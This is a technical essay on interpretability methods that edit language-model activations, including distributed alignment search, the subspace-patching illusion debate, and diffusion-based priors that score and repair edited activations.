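Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses training to find the part of the state to patch. In the simplest case this part is a single direction d of length 1, and the patched state is

h(patched) = h(base) + [d · (h(source) − h(base))] d

Training freezes the model's weights and adjusts d until the patched model gives the answer that the source's value implies. Grant and colleagues used Boundless DAS, a variant that also learns how many directions to patch.

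They measured divergence with the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points of one set must move to turn it into another. For all three methods, edited states were farther from natural states than two sets of natural states were from each other. They stress that this difference doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong. The measure treats all directions alike, so a shift that doesn't affect later layers counts as much as an equally long shift that changes the answer.

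### Harmless departures

If the next step multiplies the state h by a matrix W, adding a vector v from the null space of W (where Wv = 0) has no effect, because W(h + v) = Wh. Grant and colleagues extend this idea to f, all the computation that follows a layer. The behavioural null space contains the vectors v for which f(h + v) = f(h) at every natural state h under study.

An edit can also produce an unnatural state without changing the model's behaviour, if later layers are insensitive to the difference. Suppose two coordinates always rise and fall together, so natural states include (1, 1) and (10, 10), and later layers use only the sign of the second coordinate. Patching the second coordinate of (1, 1) into (10, 10) gives (10, 1). No text produces this state, but the output is the same as for (10, 10).

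Whether such a departure is harmless depends on the claim. An experiment can correctly identify the coordinate that controls the answer and still misrepresent what happens in the layers between the edit and the output. For example, two intermediate layers might respond to the edit in ways that cancel each other out.

### Departures that switch on unused units

Grant and colleagues constructed a small network to show how an edit can mislead. A four-coordinate state h feeds three hidden units:

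u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network assigns the input to class A if the sum of the three units is positive. Each class has two natural states. The experimenter subtracts the average B state from the average A state, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adds this difference to each B state.

| State | h | u₁, u₂, u₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
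| Natural A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Natural B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| First B state, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits turn B into A, but the first works entirely through u₃, which is zero for every natural state. Anyone who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that the network uses the added direction to recognise A.

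As a safeguard, Grant and colleagues suggest moving the edited state to the nearest mixture of natural A states. In the example, the network then no longer classifies the state as A, which they take as confirmation that the original effect came from the divergence. But the check is too strict here. Both edited states move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A states, which the network doesn't classify as A. The second edit therefore also fails the check, even though it worked through a unit that natural A states use.

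An edit can also have side effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a context value that favours it. After the first edit, the network still answers A when the context value is below 0.75, but answers C above that. With natural states, it switches to C only above 1.25. An experimenter who tested only low context values would miss this change, and nobody can test a language model in every context.

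### Training edits to stay close

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues give DAS an extra training target. Suppose a patch should produce a state that represents "first variable = u, second variable = w". They find natural states that already have both values and average them to get a target t. The counterfactual latent loss for the patched state ĥ is

L = ½‖ĥ − t‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, t)

and training minimises εL plus the usual DAS loss, where ε sets the weight of the new term. On the 7-billion-parameter model, small values of ε reduced the earth mover's distance without making the patches less accurate, where accuracy is the share of patches that produce the predicted answer.

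They also built an artificial task with ten classes and two relevant dimensions, and trained the patches using only a version of the new loss. The earth mover's distance along these dimensions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99 percent. When they transferred the learned directions to classes with different spacing, this version did better than ordinary DAS. Patches with less divergence in training were more accurate after the transfer (R² = 0.73), so divergence matters in practice, at least in this simple setting.

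The method needs natural examples of each combination of values. For the language model, Grant and colleagues had to generate a suitable text for every patch. The target is also an average, which may itself be unnatural, as in the small network. The loss penalises harmless and harmful divergence alike, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no reliable way to tell the two apart.

### The subspace-patching illusion

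A method that learns its own direction could discover an unused pathway and exploit it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described how this happens in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and called the result an interpretability illusion. Their simplest example is a network with one input x, three hidden units and one output:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals x. Unit 1 varies with the input but can't affect the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it causally disconnected. Unit 2 is dormant: it is always zero on real inputs but would change the output if it were nonzero. Unit 3 passes x to the output.

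With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching unit 3 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the disconnected unit with the dormant one. The two states differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so patching along it adds (2, 2, 0) to the base state. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

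Both patches give the same answer, and both make units 1 and 3 unequal, which never happens on real inputs. This mismatch is harmless in the first patch because the output ignores unit 1. The second patch produces its whole effect through the dormant unit and leaves the unit that carries the signal at a value of 1.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small, which completes "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model uses information about which name came first, but had not found a significant role for the MLP in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for this information in that MLP's hidden units and another in the residual stream. The table shows how much each patch reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong one, measured in logits. A reduction above 100 percent means the wrong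 name is ahead on average.

| Patched part | Reduction of the lead | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP hidden state | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 hidden units to 768 coordinates, so at least 2,304 independent directions in the hidden space are disconnected from the output. Copying the whole hidden state slightly strengthened the correct answer, but copying only one direction of it cut the correct answer's lead by almost half. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of this effect, even though that part has no effect on its own. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual-stream direction faithful to the model's computation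 because they could trace its effect on the attention heads that copy the name.

They found the same effect for factual recall. They also showed that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a small, rank-one edit of the weights. This could explain why Hase and colleagues were able to edit facts in layers that didn't seem to store them.

### The reply and what it settles

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, mainly object that natural states needn't be perpendicular to the null space of the next matrix, so a good direction may well have a disconnected part. To show this, they applied Makelov and colleagues' test to unit 3 of the small network, the obviously correct choice. The test removes the disconnected part of a direction and patches along what is left. For unit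 3, (0, 0, 1), this leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the output falls from 5 to 1.8, so the test would reject the correct direction.

The result depends on a detail of scaling. Makelov and colleagues patch the whole line that the remaining vector spans, which amounts to rescaling it to length 1. The same arithmetic then gives:

| Direction | Full patch | Remainder, as Wu and colleagues calculate | Remainder rescaled to length 1 |
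|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 3 | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Units 1 and 2 combined | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Without rescaling, the correct direction scores worse on the test than the misleading one. With rescaling, both pass. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the problem worse, but here it removes the difference. This example is too small to evaluate the test, because the network has a single output. Only one direction remains after removing the disconnected ones, and patching along it always has the full effect. In GPT-2's MLP, 768 directions can remain, so the drop from 46.7 to 13.5 percent is more informative.

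They also regard the MLP result as a failure to find any structure, because the direction flipped only 4.2 percent of predictions, although GPT-2 gets about 92 percent of these sentences right. They add that a large percentage reduction in the correct name's lead can reflect a small change. For example, lowering that name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves its lead but leaves the prediction the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a task, so one that consistently removes half the lead is important even if it flips few predictions alone. That seems right for this task, where the lead starts at about 3.5 logits.

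The objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair, so a direction that only makes the model produce the other answer would pass. The later conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) states that the effect seems strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, is an additional author of that version.

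Wu and colleagues also dispute the word "illusion". They would see a dormant pathway that can change the answer as an interesting fact about the network's causal structure. Both sides can accept the measurements. A patch that works through a dormant pathway shows what someone can make the model do, which matters for steering, but not how the model handles ordinary text.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

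Copying the whole state at the same site is a natural reference because it transfers everything the model computed there and requires no training. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared directions learned by DAS with this reference in six models with up to 1 billion parameters. The learned direction had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At those sites, the median difference was 14 percent of the effect of replacing the entire prompt.

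A part can exceed the whole because the rest of the state pushes the other way. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base states, and let w be the gradient of the output, so that a small push v changes the output by w·v. Patching along d has an effect of approximately

(w·d)(d·Δ)

and for any complete set of perpendicular directions these effects add up to w·Δ, the effect of patching the whole state. With Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), the whole state has an effect of 1. The direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −0.207. The larger number comes from moving the state along the second coordinate, which the two prompts don't differ in at all. With w = (0, 1), the whole state has no effect, but the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5. This has the form of the illusion, with a disconnected first coordinate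 and a dormant second one.

DAS is usually trained with cross-entropy, which rewards ever larger effects and therefore favours such directions. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of the whole state instead, most of the excess disappeared. At 4,300 sites, DAS had an effect even though copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with one other part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, and the median was 4 percent of the effect of replacing the prompt. Much of the excess depended on attention, since holding the attention weights fixed removed 58 percent of it but only 10 percent of the effect of whole-state patching.

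The comparison can detect inflated effects, but it can't identify the mechanism. In the three-unit network, the misleading direction has the same effect as the whole state, so that direction would pass. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated has a larger effect than the whole state (140.7 against 123.6 percent), so it would look suspicious. As Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge, their check measures the size of an effect, not whether the direction is correct. Replacing the whole state is also an imperfect reference when it's done at only some positions, because the model then runs on a mixture of two prompts. In Pythia 410M, copying the states of two words at one layer changed the answer about 20 percent more than replacing the entire prompt.

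### Errors that are worse than random ones

Replacing an activation with an SAE's reconstruction is also an edit, even if nobody intends to change the model's behaviour. Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that these reconstructions changed GPT-2's predictions considerably more than random errors of the same length. The length of the error therefore doesn't fully explain its effect.

Random errors are a weak baseline, which explains part of the gap. Suppose later layers respond to only 50 of 768 directions. A random error has on average 6.5 percent of its squared length in those directions. If an SAE error of the same length has half of its squared length there, that is 7.7 times as much, and for small errors the divergence between output distributions grows roughly with squared length. Lee and Heimersheim found later in 2024 that SAE errors no longer looked unusually harmful compared with random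 errors that better matched how activations vary. Activation plateaus may add to the gap, since they dampen random errors more than the loss of a whole feature.

A large effect on the model's prediction doesn't establish that an SAE reconstruction is unnatural. If an SAE fails to reconstruct the feature for "this text is French", the result could be a natural state for an English text, and the prediction would still change completely. Conversely, a reconstruction can be unnatural in directions that no later layer uses. To separate unnaturalness from effect size, one could compare the effect of the SAE error with that of an equally long step towards another natural activation, since both follow directions in which the model's states vary.

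### A test with several controls

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) shows how results from different edits can support each other. The researchers ask whether a model works out its confidence as it finishes the answer or only when it has to state it. They mostly studied Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions, focusing on the newline right after the answer and the colon after which the model states its confidence.

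They edited these positions in four ways:

| Edit | Result at the newline | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Add a high- or low-confidence vector | Stated confidence rises or falls, most strongly at layers 21 to 25 | The result may be an unnatural state |
| Restore the original state after replacing the answer's embeddings with averages | Confidence partly recovers, most strongly at layer 25 | The surrounding states are still corrupted |
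| Replace the state with an average over trials | Partial disruption | The average may be an unnatural state |
| Insert the state from another question | Confidence moves towards that of the other question | The vector is natural, but its combination with this prompt is new |

The same edits took effect at the colon only in later layers, from about layer 30. This order suggests that the model stores its confidence at the newline and retrieves it when needed. None of the edits had much effect at the token right after the newline.

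The last experiment has the best control, because Kumaran and colleagues also inserted states from questions with the same level of confidence as the original. These swaps introduce just as much foreign content, so they measure the general disruption from combining two prompts. Swaps between different levels of confidence moved the answer well beyond this baseline, and in the direction of the inserted state. An unused pathway could produce this pattern only if it responded specifically to the confidence of the question the state came from.

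The neighbouring token is a weaker control. If the model rarely attends to it, even a severely unnatural state there would not disrupt the answer, so the lack of disruption would be little evidence about the effect of a similar state at the newline. Kumaran and colleagues also report that their edited states stayed within the natural distribution of activations, which makes a purely artificial effect less likely, though how much less depends on how they measured this.

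### What cosine and length can rule out

A simple way to check for drift is to compare an edited state with its original in cosine and length, and then see whether two natural states differ by as much. This can rule out crude problems, such as a steering vector that doubles the length of the state or an average that falls far inside the shell of natural states. Together, the two numbers determine how far the edit moved the state:

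‖h′ − h‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖h′‖² − 2‖h‖‖h′‖ cos(h, h′)

But they don't determine the direction of the move, and harm depends mostly on direction. The three-unit network illustrates this if we add a fourth unit that always equals 20 and doesn't affect the output. Real activations often have a large shared component like this.

| State | Vector | Length | Cosine with the base state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (1, 0, 1, 20) | 20.05 | 1 |
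| Natural source | (5, 0, 5, 20) | 21.21 | 0.964 |
| Misleading patch | (3, 2, 1, 20) | 20.35 | 0.990 |

The patched state has a length between those of the two natural states and is closer to the base state than the natural source is. It would pass the check easily, even though its whole effect comes from a unit that is never active on real inputs. As Tanyel and Ayvaz point out, patching along a single direction never moves a state further than copying the whole state would, so a learned patch can activate an unused pathway without leaving the normal range of sizes.

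Subtracting the mean of the natural states before computing the cosine would reduce the effect of the shared component. The Mahalanobis distance would show that this patch is unnatural, because natural states don't vary in the second unit. In a real model the contrast is less clear, and a patch could also combine individually common values in a way that never occurs naturally. Grant and colleagues therefore also measured the distance from an edited state to a flat surface fitted through its nearest natural neighbours. This method needs many natural states from similar contexts. A generative model trained on activations might make better use of limited data.

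Functional checks can catch some problems that distances miss. Researchers can record which later neurons an edit activates and check whether the same neurons are active on natural prompts with the intended answer. In Grant and colleagues' network, the first edit would fail this check and the second would pass.

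## Can a learned model of activations test and repair validity?

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a diffusion model on one billion residual-stream vectors to learn the distribution of natural activations without assuming its shape. Many image generators use the same type of model. Their model, which they call a generative latent prior (GLP), can generate new activations and move an edited activation back towards the region that natural ones occupy.

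### How the prior learns

The training vectors come from the middle of the language model (layer 7 of Llama 1B, layer 15 of Llama 8B) as it reads web pages. Luo and colleagues leave out the beginning-of-sequence token, where massive activations usually occur, so the prior doesn't cover those states. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a recorded activation and rescale its coordinates, using each coordinate's mean and standard deviation over the data. Call the result z₀.
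2. Draw a vector ε of Gaussian noise and a noise level t between 0 and 1.
3. Mix the two: zₜ = (1 − t)z₀ + tε.
4. Give zₜ and t to a network û, the denoiser, and train it to predict ε − z₀ by minimising ‖û(zₜ, t) − (ε − z₀)‖².

This objective is called flow matching. Many combinations of activation and noise give the same mixture, so the best the denoiser can do is predict the average of ε − z₀ over all of them. That average depends on which activations are common, which is how the denoiser picks up their distribution. To generate an activation, one starts from pure noise at t = 1 and takes small steps down to t = 0:

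z(t′) = z(t) + (t′ − t) û(z(t), t)

The denoiser is a stack of gated MLP blocks without attention, because it handles one token's activation at a time. The largest version for Llama 1B has 3.3 billion parameters, more than the model it describes. With C floating-point operations of training compute, the loss follows

L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1 · C^(−0.169)

so the gap to 0.52 halves with every 60-fold increase in compute. The formula puts the largest run, at about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, near 0.76. Always predicting zero would give about 2. A floor above zero is expected, since even a perfect model of the distribution can't predict the noise exactly.

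### Fréchet distance and its blind spot

Nobody can judge a generated vector by looking at it. Luo and colleagues therefore compare 50,000 generated activations with 50,000 real ones by their Fréchet distance,

FD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2))

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of each set and tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better.

| Compared with real activations | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
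|---|---|---|
| Other real activations (the floor) | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Samples from the largest GLP | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| SAE reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |

The GLP beats the SAE clearly on Llama 1B but only modestly on Llama 8B. In both models, the distance for the GLP's samples is more than twice the floor.

Hinjos and Urcelay (2026) point out in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* that Fréchet distance uses only means and covariances. Samples from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as real activations would therefore score close to the floor, better than any GLP. Yet Finlayson and colleagues could tell such vectors from natural activations by how their length changed in later layers. A low Fréchet distance is thus weak evidence that samples are natural. Plots of the two main directions are no stricter a test, because SAE reconstructions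 also look much like real activations in them.

The SAE comparison is also uneven. The SAE starts from real activations and the GLP from pure noise, which Luo and colleagues say favors the SAE. But the SAE has to reproduce each activation, and any variation it misses counts against it, whereas the GLP only has to match the set as a whole.

A functional test is more informative. Luo and colleagues replaced Llama 8B's activations with reconstructions and measured the increase in its prediction loss, which was 0.051 with the GLP and 0.198 with the SAE. For this test, the GLP received an equal mixture of the real activation and noise (t = 0.5) and removed the noise in 20 steps.

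The two methods had different amounts of information about the original activation. An equal mixture of activation and noise can carry up to ½ log₂(1 + 1) = 0.5 bits per coordinate, or 2,048 bits for 4,096 coordinates. If an SAE describes an activation with 50 of its 131,072 features, the choice of features carries about 640 bits, plus a few bits for the strength of each. The GLP's result also depends on the noise level, and with no noise it would return the original activation and add no loss. Later layers can use the GLP's reconstructions, but the test doesn't establish that the GLP beats an SAE given equal information. A useful control would be the best denoiser for a Gaussian with the same covariance as the activations, which has a simple linear formula.

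### Repairing an edited activation

Repair uses the same procedure as reconstruction but starts from an edited activation. Noise blurs the unnatural details, and the denoiser fills in likely ones. More noise permits larger corrections but erases more of the original.

The Gaussian case shows how much survives. Suppose natural activations have standard deviation s along some direction after the rescaling. Exact denoising from t = 0.5 then turns a value x, measured from the mean, into

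x′ = (x + ε) · s / √(s² + 1)

An edit keeps 95 percent of its size if s = 3, 71 percent if s = 1 and 10 percent if s = 0.1. Repair therefore removes most of a push in a direction where natural activations hardly vary, as it should. But these percentages are also the correlations between a natural activation's values before and after repair, so in those directions repair also replaces most of the original information with noise. A GLP can keep more of that information if activations have structure that a Gaussian lacks. *Denoising as Projection* (2026) proves a related result, that denoising Gaussian data on a flat subspace becomes an exact projection only as the noise goes to zero.

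Luo and colleagues repaired activations after steering with SAE features, with persona vectors such as "evil", and with a vector for positive sentiment. A language model judged how strongly each text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. Repair made the text more fluent at the same concept score. A weaker edit can't explain this, because it would raise fluency only by lowering the concept score. In one example, the steered model continued "as a young child" by repeating "I was a very good student". With repair and a larger steering coefficient, it wrote an ordinary sentence about a story the narrator had always liked. Repair helped most with very strong edits, where the steering vector was at least as long as an average activation.

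In the small protein model ESM-2-8M, repair does more than bring overlong vectors back to a normal length. Hinjos and Urcelay showed this by rescaling every steered activation to its original length, with or without repair. At a moderate strength, steering up and steering down produced proteins that differed in hydrophobicity by 0.97 points with repair, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.11 without it.

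The other results are less favourable. The strongest steering raised the prior's average loss from 0.869 to 1.743, and one repair brought it down to 0.944, but the same model did the repairing and the scoring, so this isn't an independent check. After 30 rounds of masking a tenth of the protein, editing those positions and choosing new amino acids, the finished proteins were also no more typical with repair than without it.

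Even without steering, repair made proteins more hydrophobic, by 1.15 points if they started out hydrophilic and by 0.54 if hydrophobic. Resampling without repair moved the two groups towards each other. Hinjos and Urcelay correct for this bias, but an experimenter who didn't measure it could mistake it for an effect of the edit. One possible cause is that the prior was trained on ordinary sequences, whereas the edits were at masked positions, where natural states may look different.

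### Flagging unusual activations

Luo and colleagues suggest that a high diffusion loss could flag unusual activations, but they don't test this. Density is a poor score for unusualness because, in a standard Gaussian with 4,096 coordinates, it is about e²⁰⁴⁸ times higher at the mean, where practically no samples fall, than at a typical sample. Normalising flows, which map data to Gaussian noise through an invertible function, provide a tractable likelihood but still have this problem. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) attempts to fix it.

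Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, replace density with a ratio of its slope to its curvature:

T(x) = ‖∇ log p(x)‖² / (−tr ∇² log p(x))

For a standard Gaussian with d coordinates, this equals ‖x‖²/d, which is 0 at the mean and about 1 for typical samples. The method estimates T with a small diffusion model trained on a frozen model's activations and flags values that are rare in the reference data. On weaker models, either this method or Mahalanobis distance could perform better, but the gap became negligible as the Qwen3 models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. A learned density therefore seems to add little beyond Mahalanobis distance for detecting unfamiliar inputs to stronger models.

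*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur et al., 2026) models only safe prompts and flags prompts that look different. On Llama 3 8B, measuring the distance to the nearest cluster of safe prompts in SAE features gave an AUROC of 0.937, compared with 0.913 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.972 for a probe trained with unsafe examples. On Gemma 4 26B, Mahalanobis distance did better than the cluster method, with 0.901 compared with 0.856.

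These detectors find unusual text. An unsafe prompt still produces a natural activation, which is reachable by definition and which later layers process in the ordinary way. A detector that performs well on such prompts may therefore still miss an invalid edit. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) tests artificial changes directly, by disturbing the activations of one of two copies of a sentence and asking the model which copy was disturbed. Models often identified the right copy, and the probability they gave to the sentence's tokens didn't explain their success. The paper's suggestion that they track how far a state is off-manifold is speculation.

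### Typical for which context?

The GLP scores a single vector without its sentence. If an experimenter copies the state at "bank" from a passage about rivers into one about loans, the state gets the same score in both places. A prior could take the context into account, and two follow-ups partly do this.

*Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) predicts the average activation over an answer from the activations on the prompt. For Qwen3.5-9B, a Gaussian predicted the spread of possible answers slightly better than a flow-matching model on prompts like those in training (an error score of 0.0669 against 0.0675), and slightly worse on two sets of unfamiliar prompts. Averaging over a whole answer may smooth away structure that a flow-matching model could use, so the result may not hold for single tokens.

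*UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) trains a flow that also receives the layer, the token position and a description such as "Be helpful". To edit an activation without adding fresh noise, the method runs the flow part of the way back towards noise under one description, then forward under another. To classify an activation, it runs the flow back and then forward under each candidate description and chooses the one that reproduces the activation most closely. If the flow were computed exactly, every description would return the original activation, so the reconstruction score reflects numerical error and can't be read as a density.

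Other methods correct activations without a general density model. Wurgaft and colleagues need labelled values to fit their curves, whereas *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns the surface with an autoencoder and no labels. *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (2026) corrects states that drift away from those that lead to correct answers. Across settings, Llama 3.1 8B solved 49 to 53 percent of a set of maths problems with this method, and 21 to 50 percent with a fixed steering method. *Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy* (2025) trains an energy function E that is low for desirable states, then lowers a state's energy with the update h′ = h − η∇E(h). Because low energy means good behaviour, an unnatural state could also have low energy.

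### Why high density doesn't guarantee normal processing

Functional validity depends on the later layers, but the GLP's training doesn't involve them. Its loss weighs an error by its size, regardless of its effect on the output. Later layers amplify some directions, such as the Jacobian lens vectors in Claude, far more than others, so a repaired activation could look typical and still contain a small error with a large effect on the output.

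Repair can also change what an experiment tests. Suppose a researcher moves a weekday's state halfway from Monday to Tuesday, into the gap that Gupta and colleagues found between the days. A good prior will return a state close to one of the two days, and which one may depend on the noise. Later layers may process the result normally, but the researcher learns nothing about how they handle the midpoint. Similarly, if the researcher patches a single direction, repair alters all the other directions too, so a change in the output no longer shows what that direction does. This is harmless if the aim is fluent steering, but it defeats the purpose of a narrow causal test. Repairing the unedited state with the same noise would at least show how much of the change comes from the repair.

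A low-density activation can still be functionally valid, since rare text produces rare activations. Checking how much a repaired activation grows in length and which later neurons it activates would test its functional validity more directly than scoring its density.
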